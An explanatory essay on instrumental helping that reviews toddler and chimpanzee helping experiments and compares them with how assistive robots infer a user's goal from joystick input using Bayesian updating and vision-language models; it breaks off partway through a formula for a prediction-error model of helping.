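# How toddlers and robots help people who fail at a task

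## What instrumental helping is, and the experiment that tests it

Instrumental helping means acting so that another person reaches a practical goal they are failing to reach. For example, a man drops a pen and cannot reach it across a desk, so someone else picks it up and hands it to him. Children begin to help in this way soon after their first birthday, often before anyone asks them. Engineers are building robots to give the same kind of help to people who cannot finish a physical task alone. Such a robot is of little use unless its software can work out what the person is trying to do and the robot can do the part they cannot.

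The goal is what the person wants to bring about, here getting the pen back in his hand. The obstacle is whatever prevents this, such as distance, a closed door, full hands, or not knowing an easier way. A failed action is an attempt that visibly falls short of the goal, as when the man reaches for the pen and can't get it. Warneken (2013), in *The Development of Altruistic Behavior*, describes what a helper has to grasp as a gap between what the person wanted and what happened. The helper can see the pen on the floor but has to infer from the man's behavior that he wants it back.

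In ordinary speech, "helping" covers more than instrumental helping. Dunfield (2014), in *A construct divided*, sorts the things small children do for others by the problem they respond to. Instrumental helping responds to a practical difficulty, sharing to the lack of something another person has, and comforting to distress. Her example is a person who is crying while their stomach rumbles. If hunger caused the tears, food will stop them, but if the person is too upset to eat, food won't help and company may. Dunfield separates the three kinds partly because of an experiment in which two-, three- and four-year-olds met four cases of each. Individual children responded consistently within a kind, but how often a child helped with practical problems did not predict how often the same child shared or comforted. She also notes that children do not help more when a person with a practical problem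 also looks sad.

Obeying a request and finishing an act for its own sake are harder to tell from helping, because the child's movements can be identical. A child who passes the pen when told to has not had to work out the adult's goal. Children also like to complete things. In an experiment that Dunfield summarises, 18-month-olds watched an adult try and fail to pull a toy dumbbell apart or hang a hoop on a post. When the children got the objects themselves, they tended to complete these actions, though they had never seen either done. They had inferred the adult's goal from the failed attempts alone, but they were not helping, because the adult did not benefit.

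### The steps of help

Dunfield lists three things that a helper needs: to notice that the other person has a problem, to find its cause, and to want to do something about it. Bridgers and Gweon (2018), in *Means-Inference as a Source of Variability in Early Helping*, split the work differently. They separate goal inference, which is working out what the person is trying to achieve, from means inference, which is working out what the helper could do about it. Means inference includes the question whether the action is within the helper's power, allowed, and worth the effort. Put together, the two accounts give four steps:

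1. Read the goal.
2. Find the means.
3. Decide to act.
4. Act, or share the action with the person.

A helper can fail at any of these. A toddler who only watches a man struggle with a cupboard may not see what he wants, may not know how the door opens, may doubt that touching it is allowed, or may not care. Researchers who count only acts of help cannot tell which reason applies, so a child's inaction is poor evidence of unkindness.

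An assistive robot does part of a physical task for a person who cannot do all of it unaided. For example, someone who cannot close her hand round a cup might use a motorised arm fixed to her wheelchair. She pushes a joystick, and the arm moves towards the cup and grips it. Steering every movement this way is slow, because the arm has more joints than the joystick has directions. To do more than follow the joystick, the software has to estimate which object on the table she is reaching for, find a path and a grip that will work, decide whether to step in at that moment, and blend its own movement with hers. These are the same four steps, except that in the third the robot follows a rule its builders wrote, so there is no need to assume it has a motive.

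### Twenty-four toddlers and ten problems

Psychologists had watched young children join in with sweeping and tidying long before anyone ran a controlled test of helping. Those observations were weak evidence that children meant to help, because a toddler may push a broom for fun. Warneken and Tomasello designed the experiment in *Altruistic Helping in Human Infants and Young Chimpanzees* (2006) to address this weakness. They put 24 children aged 18 months into ten situations in which a man they didn't know had trouble achieving a goal. Each situation had a matched control with much the same objects and movements, in which the man had no problem. If children merely enjoy the action, they should perform it equally often in both conditions.

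The ten tasks fell into four categories: the man could not reach an object, a physical obstacle stopped him, his action had a wrong result that a child could correct, or he was using the wrong method. The table lists all ten tasks. Its descriptions of the four in which children did not reliably help come from Bridgers and Gweon.

| Kind of problem | Task | What the man fails to do | More help than in the control? |
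|---|---|---|---|
| Object out of reach | Marker | Pick up a marker that he dropped while drawing | Yes |
| Object out of reach | Clothespin | Pick up a clothespin that he dropped while hanging towels | Yes |
| Object out of reach | Paper ball | Reach the paper balls on the child's side of the table | Yes |
| Object out of reach | Cap | Reach his own cap | No |
| Physical obstacle | Cabinet | Put magazines into a closed cabinet with his hands full | Yes |
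| Physical obstacle | Chair | Sit down on a chair that has a bottle on the seat | No |
| Wrong result | Books | Place a book on top of a stack | Yes |
| Wrong result | Clips | Place the last clips on a board | No |
| Wrong means | Flap | Get a spoon out of a box through a hole too small for his hand | Yes |
| Wrong means | Tool | Get blocks out of a tall box with his bare hand | No |

Each child saw all ten tasks, five with the problem and five in the control version, so each task compared twelve children who saw the man in difficulty with twelve who did not. When the problem arose, the man looked only at the object for the first ten seconds. For the next ten he looked back and forth between the object and the child, and for the last ten he kept doing so and also named the problem ("My marker!"). Because he added cues gradually, Warneken and Tomasello could see how much prompting a child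 needed. He never asked for help, and he did not reward or praise children who helped. In control trials he looked at the object with a neutral face for 20 seconds.

Children performed the helpful action more often than the control group in six of the ten tasks, including at least one in each category. Twenty-two of the 24 children helped at least once. They took 5.2 seconds to help on average, and 84% of the helping acts came within the first ten seconds, before the man had looked at the child or mentioned his problem.

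The evidence for the six successes varies in strength. For five of them, Warneken and Tomasello report a t value, the difference between the two group averages divided by the uncertainty of that difference, so larger values mean a clearer gap. The values were 4.38 for the clothespin, 4.30 for the paper ball, 3.08 for the cabinet, 2.70 for the marker and 2.33 for the books. The flap task had a single trial per child and was significant on a different test at the usual 5% threshold. Ten comparisons at that threshold would produce a false positive about once in every two such experiments, so six successes are very unlikely to be luck. But any one of the weaker results could still be a fluke, and I would not rely heavily on the books or the flap alone.

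The figure of 22 out of 24 is also weaker evidence than it sounds, because a child had to help only once in five chances to be counted, and in several tasks a chance included more than one trial. The comparison with the control groups and the rates in particular tasks are better evidence. Bridgers and Gweon put helping at over 60% in three of the four reaching tasks.

### The dropped marker and the thrown marker

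The marker task illustrates this kind of control. In the test version, the man is drawing, accidentally drops the marker and reaches for it without success. In the control version, he throws it on the floor on purpose and does not reach for it. The marker, the floor and the distance are the same in both versions, and in both the child can walk over, pick up the marker and hand it back.

Toddlers tend to fetch things that have just hit the floor, and Warneken and Tomasello (2009), in *Varieties of altruism in children and chimpanzees*, give that habit as the reason for including a version in which the marker is thrown. A child who just fetches fallen objects would return the thrown marker too. So would a child who wants to hold the marker, have the scene put back as it was, or see the marker fall again. Children returned the dropped marker more often, so none of these explains the difference.

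The two versions still differ in more than whether the man needs help. He drops the marker by accident and reaches for it in one version but not in the control, and his face is neutral only in the control. A child might therefore respond to the outstretched arm, regardless of whether the drop was an accident. *Spontaneous Altruism by Chimpanzees and Young Children* (Warneken, Hare, Melis and colleagues, 2007) reports a later experiment in which an object was out of an adult's reach but within the child's, and the adult either reached for it or did not. Helping depended on the reach, which suggests that the outstretched arm also prompts much of the helping in the marker task.

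Timing is a smaller worry. The man could struggle for 30 seconds, while the control could last only 20, and in the control he never looked at the child. But most help came in the first ten seconds, when he looked only at the object in both versions. Warneken and Tomasello (2007), in *Helping and Cooperation at 14 Months of Age*, also removed much of the mismatch. They ran the six successful tasks with 24 children of 14 months, and had the man look back and forth between object and child in the control trials too, for 20 seconds after the first ten. These younger children still helped more often than in the control trials with the marker, the clothespin and the paper ball, but not with the cabinet, the books or the flap.

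That leaves the possibility that a child takes the reach for a request and obeys it. Warneken and Tomasello offer three observations against this from the 14-month-olds:

- Requests usually come with eye contact or words, yet 71% of the helping acts fell in the phase before the man looked up or spoke.
- Most children handed the object straight over. In only a quarter of the helping acts did they keep it for a while first, so they seem to have meant to give it from the start.
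- The man made a grasping movement, unlike the open palm with which adults usually ask for things, and in the paper-ball task he reached with tongs.

The second observation is the weakest evidence, since a child responding to a request would also hand the object straight over. The cabinet task is better evidence than any of the three observations. A man who bumps into a closed door with his arms full makes no gesture that a toddler could easily take for "give me that", and the 18-month-olds opened the door for him. The 14-month-olds did not do so reliably, so it is harder to rule out that children of that age were responding to a request.

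The books task has a different weakness. A child who puts the slipped book on the stack may be helping the man, or may be finishing a job whose intended result is obvious, as the children with the dumbbell did. The control, in which he lays the book beside the stack as if he meant it to go there, cannot separate these explanations, because it removes the visible failure that would prompt either response. Handing over a marker is less open to this doubt, because the child gives the object up to the person who wants it. The control conditions were not designed to show why the child does this.

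The basic result has held up. *The proximate regulation of prosocial behaviour* (2024), a review, reports that children in Brazil, Canada, Germany, India and Peru help in such tasks from the second year of life, unasked and unrewarded, and help little or not at all when the adult has no problem. Overall rates of helping vary between countries and can be modest. The 14-month-olds helped in 28% of the trials in which the man had a problem, and in 39% of those that involved reaching, though most of them helped at least once.

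### Three chimpanzees

Warneken and Tomasello gave much the same tasks to three young chimpanzees, aged 36, 54 and 54 months, who had been raised by humans all their lives. A caretaker they saw every day played the person who needed help. Each chimpanzee did both versions of each task on consecutive days.

All three chimpanzees helped when their caretaker was reaching for something. Across the five reaching tasks, each had up to 13 chances per condition to fetch an object. Alex did so 5 times when she needed it and 0 times in the control condition, Annet 9 and 0 times, and Alexandra 10 and 3 times. Each difference is larger than chance would readily produce. The chimpanzees were slower than the children, with an average delay of 12.9 seconds, and more often held the object for some seconds before handing it over. The caretaker also had to call them by name to keep their attention. They did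 not help reliably in tasks involving obstacles, wrong results or wrong means, even in two extra tasks that made her difficulty more obvious and gave them more time to respond.

Three chimpanzees are a small sample, and the comparison with the children is uneven. The chimpanzees were older and were helping someone they knew well, while the toddlers helped a man they had just met. The chimpanzees had also been rewarded in the past for handing over objects they were already holding, though never, according to Warneken and Tomasello, for fetching objects that were out of a person's reach.

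The 2007 study addressed some of this. It tested 36 wild-born chimpanzees at a Ugandan sanctuary, and the person who needed help was someone they had barely met. They too handed him the object when he reached for it, whether or not he offered a reward. In a further experiment, one chimpanzee tried to get through a door held shut by a chain, and another in the next room often released the chain. This is help with an obstacle, so chimpanzees may be able to help with more than reaching. Critics reply that a chimpanzee may work a peg or a chain because a neighbour's efforts draw attention to it, whether or not this helps the neighbour. Melis, Engelmann and Warneken (2018) reject that reading in *Chimpanzee helping is real, not a byproduct*.

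Warneken and Tomasello suggest that reaching was the easy case for the three chimpanzees in their 2006 study, because an arm stretched towards an object makes the goal plain and the right response follows almost directly from it. On this account, the chimpanzees were willing to help but could not tell what the caretaker wanted when she bumped into a door or stacked things wrongly. Warneken and Tomasello also allow that the chimpanzees may have had a weaker wish to help, which would produce the same scores.

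## Working out what the person is trying to do

Reaching is the plainest cue to a goal, and children can understand it long before they can help anyone. In a test that the psychologist Amanda Woodward introduced in 1998, infants watch a hand reach repeatedly for one of two toys, and then an experimenter swaps the toys' positions. Six-month-olds look longer when the hand then reaches for the other toy in the old position than when it reaches for the same toy in its new position. They have linked the reach to the toy rather than the direction. *Goal attributions and instrumental helping at 14 and 24 months of age* (Hobbs and Spelke, 2015) reviews this work and adds that seven-month-olds can identify the goal even when the action fails and the hand never reaches it.

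The path a person takes is also a cue to their goal. In an experiment in *Young Children's Understanding of Helping as Increasing Another Agent's Utility*, 24 infants aged 12 months watched a character approach an object after a helper had cleared the way. They looked longer when the character took a needless detour than when it went straight to the object. People tend to look longer at what they did not expect, so the infants seem to have expected someone who wants an object to take the direct route.

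A person's goal is harder to work out when their action is only a step toward it. Woo (2023) notes in *Infants and toddlers leverage their understanding of action goals to evaluate agents* that infants of 5 to 10 months correctly identify the goal of a direct reach, but when someone opens a box to get what is inside, they tend to think the goal is to open the box. A helper who makes that mistake might hold the lid open instead of passing the person the toy inside.

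### Cues other than the arm

When a person isn't reaching for what they want, a helper has to combine weaker cues, such as gaze and words. In Warneken and Tomasello's tasks, most of the 14-month-olds who helped did so before the man looked at them or spoke. But 20% of the helping acts came after he began looking back and forth, and 9% after he named the problem. These later cues may still have mattered to the slower children, since only those who had not yet helped received them.

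A person's voice can show that something was an accident. In the Flap task, the man's spoon slipped through a hole in a box and he said "Oops!". In the control condition, he threw it in with a playful tone. The objects also suggest what should happen next, as with a half-finished stack of books or a closed door in front of a man whose arms are full. So does what the person did just before. Warneken and Tomasello did not vary these cues one at a time, so their tasks cannot show how much each contributes.

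The Cabinet task depends on the last of these cues. In the test version, the man first puts one load inside the cabinet, and in the control version he puts it on top. In both versions he then comes back with his arms full and bumps into the closed doors, so a child who saw only the bump could not tell the versions apart. Bridgers and Gweon point out that the bump could mean that he wants the doors open, is trying to get round the cabinet, or is banging into it for fun. The 18-month-olds opened the doors more often in the test version, so they probably used the earlier trip to work out what he wanted.

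The Clips task has the opposite problem. The man either tries and fails to put the last three clips on a board (the test) or deliberately lays them beside it (the control). In both versions, a row of clips is already on the board. Bridgers and Gweon suggest that this row made the goal too clear, so children thought he wanted the last clips there too, even when he had set them aside on purpose. They call this speculation, and nobody has tested it, for example by starting with an empty board. If they are right, the task counts as a failure in the results even though the children had a sensible idea of the goal. A missing difference between test and control can mean that children saw no goal in either version or the same goal in both.

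### What 14-month-olds miss

Warneken and Tomasello's 14-month-olds helped reliably only in the three reaching tasks, and the strength of the evidence varies even among these. The t value was 4.47 for the paper ball, 2.49 for the marker and 1.79 for the clothespin. Warneken and Tomasello tested only for a difference in the direction they had predicted, which makes it easier to get a significant result. On a two-sided test, the clothespin result would miss the usual 5% threshold. The t values for the Cabinet (0.93) and the Books (0.32) were far too low to be significant.

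Some of the children who failed to help may still have understood the goal. In the Flap task, some children tried to reach the spoon through the hole, as the man had done. They seem to have known that he wanted the spoon but not how to get it.

Hobbs and Spelke designed five experiments to test separately whether children recognize a person's goal and whether they use it to help. In the first, 18 children of about 14 months watched a woman reach for a ball or a teddy bear 6 to 12 times, until they grew bored. The toys then changed places. Like the infants in Woodward's test, the children looked longer when she took the other toy (t = 2.29), so they had registered which one she wanted.

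In the second experiment, 18 other children of the same age had to act on that knowledge. The woman reached three times for one of two toys. Then the toys moved to the child's side of a raised platform, where she could neither see nor reach them. She looked at the empty platform, said "oh, where did it go?", held out an open palm and asked for help. Children handed her a toy in 72% of these trials, so they were willing to help and understood that she wanted something. But they gave her the toy she had reached for in an average of 1.28 of the four trials and the other toy in 1.61, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

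Children of 24 months did better in the same procedure. In four trials, they gave the woman the toy she had reached for an average of 2.78 times and the other toy 1.56 times. (The averages add up to more than four, presumably because some children handed over both.) The difference was just statistically significant (t = 2.15, where a two-sided test with 18 children requires 2.11). The two-year-olds were not reliably right on the first trial, when ten gave her the toy she had reached for, seven gave the other, and one gave both. The woman thanked them whatever they handed over, so they cannot have learned the right answer from her reactions. The result is evidence of a change between 14 and 24 months, but the effect was modest and the group was small.

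The younger children may have forgotten which toy she wanted. To check this, Hobbs and Spelke ran a fourth experiment in which they showed 14-month-olds the reaching as many times as in the first experiment. The children still did not choose reliably, averaging 1.83 right choices and 1.28 wrong ones. But they did make more right choices than wrong ones on average, and a group of 18 is too small to rule out a weak ability.

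The fifth experiment brought back the live cues. The woman could now see both toys, and she looked at one, stretched towards it with a grasping hand and said that she couldn't reach. For half of the 36 children it was the toy she had taken before, and for the other half it was the one she had ignored. Children gave her the toy she was now reaching for more often than the other (p = 0.003), and her earlier choices made no detectable difference. Those choices should have mattered if toddlers wanted to see her play with something new, so the result rules out that explanation of the earlier failures. Because she both looked and reached, the experiment cannot show whether children relied on her gaze or her arm.

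At 14 months, children can tell what someone wants and hand over the right object while the person is still reaching for it. Once the reaching stops, they do not seem to use what they saw to choose which object to give. Hobbs and Spelke leave open whether this is because toddlers of this age do not think of wants as lasting, do not fully understand what helping is, or cannot use the memory quickly enough while they act. They also excluded many children who would not hand over anything, including 13 of the 55 who started the fifth experiment, so the results describe the more willing toddlers.

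*Is young children's helping affected by helpees' need*, a later paper, suggests a simpler explanation, that infants are responding to signals in a familiar routine. Most studies teach that routine in a warm-up game of passing objects back and forth, and infants help far less without it. Hobbs and Spelke's warm-up included an adult asking for toys back with an open palm. Their fifth experiment also fits this explanation, since a child could succeed by reaching for whatever the woman reached for, without understanding what she wanted. The 18-month-olds who opened the cabinet are harder to explain this way.

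### How a robot estimates the goal from a joystick

In shared autonomy, a person steers a robot and the robot adds its own movements towards the goal it infers. The usual method starts with a list of candidate goals, such as the objects on a table. The software gives each goal a starting probability and revises the numbers with every movement of the joystick. A goal gains if the movement makes sense for someone who wants it, and loses if it doesn't. Javdani, Admoni and colleagues (2017), in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming*, use Bayes' rule for this, the standard rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence. Written for one input at a time, it is:

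$$P_t(g) = \frac{L(u_t \mid x_t, g)\,P_{t-1}(g)}{\sum_{h \in G} L(u_t \mid x_t, h)\,P_{t-1}(h)}$$

- $G$ is the list of candidate goals, $g$ is the goal whose probability the software is working out, and $h$ stands for each goal on the list in turn.
- $u_t$ is the person's joystick input at step $t$, and $x_t$ is the state of the scene at that moment, mainly the position of the robot's hand.
- $P_{t-1}(g)$ is the probability of $g$ before this input, and $P_t(g)$ is the probability after it. $P_0(g)$ is the starting probability.
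- $L(u_t \mid x_t, g)$ is the likelihood: how probable this input would be, in this position, from a person whose goal was $g$.

The sum underneath makes the new probabilities add up to one.

Suppose a mug and a bottle are on the table, and the software starts by giving each a 0.5 probability of being the one the user wants. She then nudges the joystick in a way that is three times as likely if she wants the mug as if she wants the bottle. Only this ratio matters, so the likelihoods can be set to 0.6 for the mug and 0.2 for the bottle. Multiplying each by 0.5 gives 0.30 and 0.10, and dividing the mug's 0.30 by their sum, 0.40, gives it a probability of 0.75. A second such nudge gives 0.6 × 0.75 = 0.45 for the mug and 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05 for the bottle, which raises the mug's probability to 0.9. If she then nudges just as clearly towards the bottle, the mug's probability falls back to 0.75.

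The starting probabilities matter as much as the nudges. If the software had a record of this user picking the bottle nine times out of ten, the mug would start at 0.1, and the same two nudges would raise it only to 0.5.

The threefold ratio has to come from somewhere. Javdani and colleagues assume that people steer more or less efficiently, so that an input becomes less likely the more it would waste. In their model the likelihood is

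$$L(u \mid x, g) = \exp\big(V_g(x) - Q_g(x,u)\big)$$

where $V_g(x)$ is the lowest cost at which the person could still reach $g$ from the current position, and $Q_g(x,u)$ is the cost if she makes the input $u$ first and then carries on as well as possible. Their difference is the cost that the input wastes. An input that wastes nothing on the way to the mug, but would waste 1.1 units on the way to the bottle, is exp(1.1), or about three, times likelier for the mug. This is much the same assumption that the 12-month-olds made about the character who took a detour. The engineers had to write the cost function by hand, and they call it "by no means the best".

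Some earlier methods inferred the person's goal only from where the robot's hand had started and where it was now. If the robot has been helping, it caused part of that movement itself. Software that already rates a mug as the likely goal would move the hand towards the mug, treat the new position as further evidence, and rate the mug as even more likely. Javdani and colleagues avoid this loop by scoring each joystick input separately, so that only the person's inputs count as evidence.

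The method assumes that the user's goal is fixed and that the user doesn't adjust their steering to allow for the robot's help. It also treats successive inputs as independent evidence. The software runs 50 times a second, so if each reading tripled the odds that the user wants the mug, a flick lasting a twenty-fifth of a second would raise the probability from 0.5 to 0.9. A working system needs to give each reading much less weight or smooth the signal. *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks* (Fu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) averages the joystick signal over one second and caps each goal's probability at 0.95.

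### Where the list of goals comes from

The formula can only divide probability among goals already on the list, and nobody can list every goal in a kitchen in advance. *Toward Zero-Shot User Intent Recognition in Shared Autonomy* (Belsare, Karimi and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that builds the list using a camera on the robot's wrist. Software counts the objects in view, groups the camera's depth points into that many clusters and takes the centre of each cluster as a possible goal. It then scores each goal by how well the joystick input points at it (weight 0.3) and how near the robot's hand is to it (weight 0.7). The score therefore favours the closest object, and because the list contains only positions, it can't represent what the person wants to do with an object.

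Liu, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Casper*, use vision-language models, neural networks trained on pictures and text that can answer questions about an image, to supply this knowledge. Their example is a user moving a jar of pasta towards a laptop and a cooking pot. The laptop may be closer, but people pour pasta into pots. CASPER, their system, works in four steps while the user goes on steering:

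1. One model looks at the scene and lists plausible pairs of an action and an object, leaving out, for instance, "place" when the gripper is empty.
2. A second model receives a series of recent images, with the gripper's path marked on them, and picks the likeliest pair.
3. The software runs the second step several times in parallel and goes ahead only if enough of the answers agree.
4. The robot announces its guess aloud, and the user accepts or rejects it with a key.

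Thirteen able-bodied people tried CASPER on tasks with several steps, such as going through a door. They succeeded in 88.9% of attempts, against 76.4% when they steered unaided and 45.0% with a version that applied Bayes' rule to the gripper's distance from each object. Those figures measure the whole system, so Liu and colleagues also tested goal inference alone by replaying recorded steering and checking which action and object each method chose. Even without the marks on the images, CASPER beat the distance-based methods by more than ten points. One of those methods chose to pour the pasta into a box of sweetener because the gripper had moved towards the box.

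Waiting for agreement also reduced wrong guesses. When a user held a toy between a basket and a bag, the software made no suggestion until the movement became clearer. But repeated runs of one model can agree on the wrong goal if the model misreads the scene in the same way each time, and then only the user's key press can stop the mistake.

CASPER does not keep goal probabilities from one moment to the next, but Fu and colleagues do, by combining a language model with Bayesian updating. Their software asks the language model many times to propose goals, based on a written description of the scene and of what the user has done so far. It drops the goals that come up only once and sets each remaining goal's starting probability by how often the model proposed it. It then uses joystick inputs to update those probabilities by Bayes' rule, treating an input as more likely under a goal the more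 closely it lines up with the movement the robot would make for that goal. If the input points away from what every goal requires, the robot leaves control with the user.

In a study with 12 participants, this system inferred the goal more accurately than CASPER, and some participants complained that CASPER "kept interrupting by predicting the wrong goal". However, the system's own designers ran the comparison, and they ran CASPER on a different model than Liu and colleagues had.

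Someone who picks up an apple may want it on a plate, in a basket or in another person's hand, so even correctly identifying the current action can leave the goal unclear. *I See What You Want* (Jia, Qu and colleagues, 2026) trains a vision-language model to describe both the current action and the larger aim in free text, instead of choosing from a list. The descriptions were scored by similarity in meaning to a reference text, where 1 is a perfect match. On the larger aim, GPT-4o scored 0.470, the newer GPT-5.6 Luna scored 0.554, and the paper's own model, trained on 5,500 recorded robot episodes, scored 0.821. That model still scored 0.717 when neither the action nor the aim had appeared in training. Part of its lead may come from wording, because only it had learned the phrasing of the reference texts. Other AI models wrote the first drafts of those texts, and people checked about half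 of the episodes.

### What child and robot need to know beforehand

A robot that works from a fixed list of goals must be given every possible goal, where it is, how likely it is at the start and how people steer towards it. The newer systems get the possible goals and their starting likelihoods from a model trained on large amounts of text and images, which has learned what people usually do with objects such as pots and sponges. They still need some preparation. CASPER can only offer actions from a library of prepared skills, and Belsare and colleagues told their robot in advance where objects could be put down.

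A toddler has less general knowledge and no list of possible goals. The child's own taste may be the closest thing to a starting probability. Hobbs and Spelke describe a 1997 experiment by Repacholi and Gopnik in which an adult showed that she liked one food and then asked for some. Children of 18 months gave her the food she liked, even when they preferred the other, but children of 14 months gave her the food they liked themselves.

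The robot's job is easier in one respect. The person uses the joystick to signal to it deliberately, and its software can store every input, so it can easily use what the person did earlier, which the 14-month-olds could not do. The man with the marker was not trying to direct the children, so those who helped him had to notice for themselves that his movements were aimed at something they could fetch.

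## Working out what would help

A child who sees that the man wants the marker he is reaching for has little left to work out, because the child can just hand it to him. Many problems are harder even when the goal is obvious. A woman whose computer has frozen can easily say what she wants, but a willing friend may not know how to fix it. Bridgers and Gweon argue that finding a remedy is often the hard part of helping, because people who need help know their own goal and often state it, but don't know how to achieve it.

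Means inference therefore starts with finding the cause of the problem, and a child can get stuck there despite a strong wish to help.

### Three clear goals and little help

In three of the 2006 tasks (Cap, Chair and Tool), the man's goal seems about as clear as it did in the marker task, but 18-month-olds did not reliably help. Bridgers and Gweon call the Tool task the Rake task because the man needed a rake to get the blocks out. They compare each of these tasks with similar ones in which children did help.

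| Little or no reliable help | Similar task with help | What differed for the child |
|---|---|---|
| Tool (rake) | Flap | Children had watched the man use the rake but never used it. They had lifted the flap themselves. |
| Chair | Cabinet | Children had no earlier chance to take an object off the chair. They did have a chance to open the cabinet doors. |
| Cap | Marker, clothespin, paper ball | The cap was the man's own, so children may have doubted that they could touch it. |

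The procedures did differ in the practice they gave children, but the idea that this explains the results is a guess, and Bridgers and Gweon themselves call the comparisons speculative. Two pairs of tasks and one odd case are very little evidence, and the tasks in each pair also differ in other ways. Pulling blocks out of a box with a rake takes more skill than lifting a flap, so children might have failed with the rake even after practising. The chair is better evidence for their argument, since taking a bottle off a seat is no harder than opening a door. A child who didn't move the bottle probably lacked the idea or the confidence rather than the skill.

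The explanation for the cap is the weakest, because nobody asked the children whether they thought the cap was off limits, and a marker that a man has just been drawing with might seem to be his as well. To test the first two explanations, a researcher could let half of the children practise with the rake or clear the chair beforehand, and see whether those children helped more.

### Swapping a toy or turning it over

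A cleaner test keeps the goal the same and changes only what would help. Bridgers, Altman and Gweon (2017), in *How can I help?*, did this with 52 children aged two and three. They used three identical-looking toys, each with a yellow button on one side and a red button on the other. The yellow button played music on two of the toys and did nothing on the third, and the red buttons never did anything. Each child first learned this by taking turns with an experimenter to press all the buttons.

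A second woman, who had been out of the room, then came back and said that she loved music. She took one toy and pressed the button on top, but nothing happened. She pressed it again, said that she really wanted to play music, and asked the child for help. Her toy lay on one side of her and a tray with the other two toys on the opposite side, too far apart for the child to approach both at once.

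For half of the children, the toys lay with the yellow side up. The woman had pressed the button that ought to work, so hers had to be the broken toy, and only a different toy would help. For the other half, the red side was up. She had pressed a button that never works on any toy, so the child could help by turning a toy over to show her the yellow button.

In the yellow-side-up group, 19 of 26 children went first to the tray. In the red-side-up group, 7 of 26 did, and the other 19 went to the toy she had already tried. A difference this large would occur by chance about twice in a thousand such experiments (p = 0.002). The children also knew what to do with the toy they chose. All 19 who went to the tray in the first group offered the woman a yellow button, and so did all 25 children in the second group whose actions the camera captured.

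Bridgers and colleagues write that the two groups were equally successful, but 19 out of 26 and 25 out of 25 are significantly different, with a reported p value of 0.01. Most of the gap comes from the scoring, because children in the red-side-up group could succeed with any toy, while those in the other group could succeed only with a toy from the tray.

Because the woman stated her goal, children did not have to infer it, and their choices depended on why she had failed. A simpler rule could explain part of the result. Children might look for a yellow button that has not just failed, which would lead them to the tray in the first group and to any of the three toys in the second, where they might prefer the woman's toy because she had just been handling it. Bridgers and colleagues accept this possibility. Even this rule requires children to remember which buttons make music and notice that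 one did not.

The experiment is much weaker evidence about motive. A child who only wanted to hear the music would also have found a working button, and Bridgers and colleagues say that their design cannot fully separate that motive from a wish to help.

The result also can't explain why 18-month-olds ignored the rake, because these children were at least six months older. The reasoning may start earlier, though. Bridgers and colleagues describe a 2011 experiment by Gweon and Schulz in which 16-month-olds failed to make a toy work. If they had seen the toy work only some of the time for everyone, they reached for another toy. If they had seen it work for some people and not for others, they were more likely to hand it to their mother. They seem to have worked out whether the toy or their own action had caused the failure. It is not known whether children of that age can do the same for someone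 else's failure.

### Help that makes a goal cheaper to reach

Often more than one action would help, some more than others. For example, clearing the short path to a door helps a person carrying shopping more than clearing the long one. *Young Children's Understanding of Helping as Increasing Another Agent's Utility* defines helping as acting with the aim of raising someone else's utility, which is what a goal is worth to them minus the effort of reaching it. A helper can try to reduce the effort or increase the reward. This definition allows for degrees of help, and it includes helping a person who would have managed alone.

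The researchers first looked for this idea in 12-month-olds, in two experiments with 24 infants each. The infants watched cartoons in which one character wanted an object behind a barrier. When the character was alone, he took a long way round. When a helper was present, the helper opened a shorter route. In the test of the first experiment, two doors blocked the way, both equally far from the helper, who opened either the door to the short route or the door to a longer one. If infants expected a helper to save the character as much effort as possible, they should have looked longer when the helper opened the door to the longer route. They looked for 20.8 seconds on average in that case and 17.8 seconds when he opened the door to the short route, which is not a reliable difference.

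The second experiment used an easier contrast, in which the helper moved either an obstacle that blocked the direct path or one that blocked nothing. Infants looked at the two events for about the same time, 16.4 seconds for the useful action and 15.9 for the useless one.

The researchers report these results as Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data. The first experiment's factor of 0.54 means that the data were about twice as likely if infants had no such expectation, which is hardly evidence either way. The second factor, 0.11, means that they were about nine times as likely, which is fairly good evidence that infants did not tell the useful action from the useless one. The cartoons were probably not too dull or confusing, because in the control experiment described earlier, infants who saw the same cartoons looked longer when the character himself took a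 needless detour (a factor of 324). They understood what he wanted and what an efficient path was, but did not apply this to the helper.

Children can judge a helper by the right standard in other settings, though their idea of that standard changes with age. Woo showed 8-month-olds and 15-month-olds a character who tried and failed to open a box with a toy inside while two helpers watched. The toys then changed places, and the helpers opened different boxes. The children judged the two helpers differently, in ways that fit how well each age group understands that people open a box to get what is in it.

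The 2025 study then tested 64 three-year-olds over video chat. They met a green circle called a kobo, who likes apples. In one task, two rocks blocked two gaps in a wall, and the children chose which rock to move for him. They chose the gap that gave the shorter path 58.7% of the time when there was one apple, and 45.3% when there was an apple behind each gap. Neither figure differs reliably from the 50% expected from guessing.

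In another task, two other kobos each moved a rock, and the children said which one had helped. They chose the kobo who had shortened the path 61.4% of the time when the other had moved an irrelevant rock, and 64.1% when the other had blocked the short path. The study reports that both results are above chance, but it uses 89% intervals. With the more common 95% interval, the first result would probably not count as above chance. When one rock was irrelevant, 33 of the 64 children first answered "both", compared with 4 when one kobo had blocked the path. The blocking question always came last, so practice may explain some of that improvement.

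Either rock the three-year-olds chose would help the kobo, which could not get any apple until one of the rocks moved. The kobo's longer walk was no extra effort for the children, and they helped well enough without looking for the best way to help. Other work that the study reviews suggests that preschoolers care about difficulty when they choose whom to help. Children of three to five sent a puppet to help someone building a hard tower rather than an easy one. However, they may have thought that the person with the hard tower was more likely to fail, which is different from wanting to save her effort.

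### A program that finishes what it expects to see

A helper might not need to know how hard a task is for someone else. In 2014, Baraglia, Nagai and Asada proposed in *Prediction Error Minimization for Emergence of Altruistic Behavior* that infants help because something they expected to see has not happened, and they act to make it happen. They offered this as an alternative to the idea that early empathy makes infants help, and wrote a program to test whether the mechanism could produce helping.

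In training, the program receives descriptions of completed actions, broken into steps such as "reach for", "grasp", "open" and "put", with the objects involved. It stores them as a branching tree. After "reach for the ball" and "grasp the ball", for instance, one branch might lead to "throw" and another to "open the box". The program records how often each step has occurred and how long it usually takes.

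In testing, it receives an action that stops partway. It finds the likeliest next step for which the necessary objects are present, and then calculates a prediction error, written PE, which grows as that step fails to arrive:

$$PE = \beta \cdot P \cdot (1 - e^{-O}) \cdot (1 - e^{\,T - t})$$

- $P$ is the probability of the predicted next step, given the step the program has just seen.
- $O$ is the number of times the program met that next step in training.
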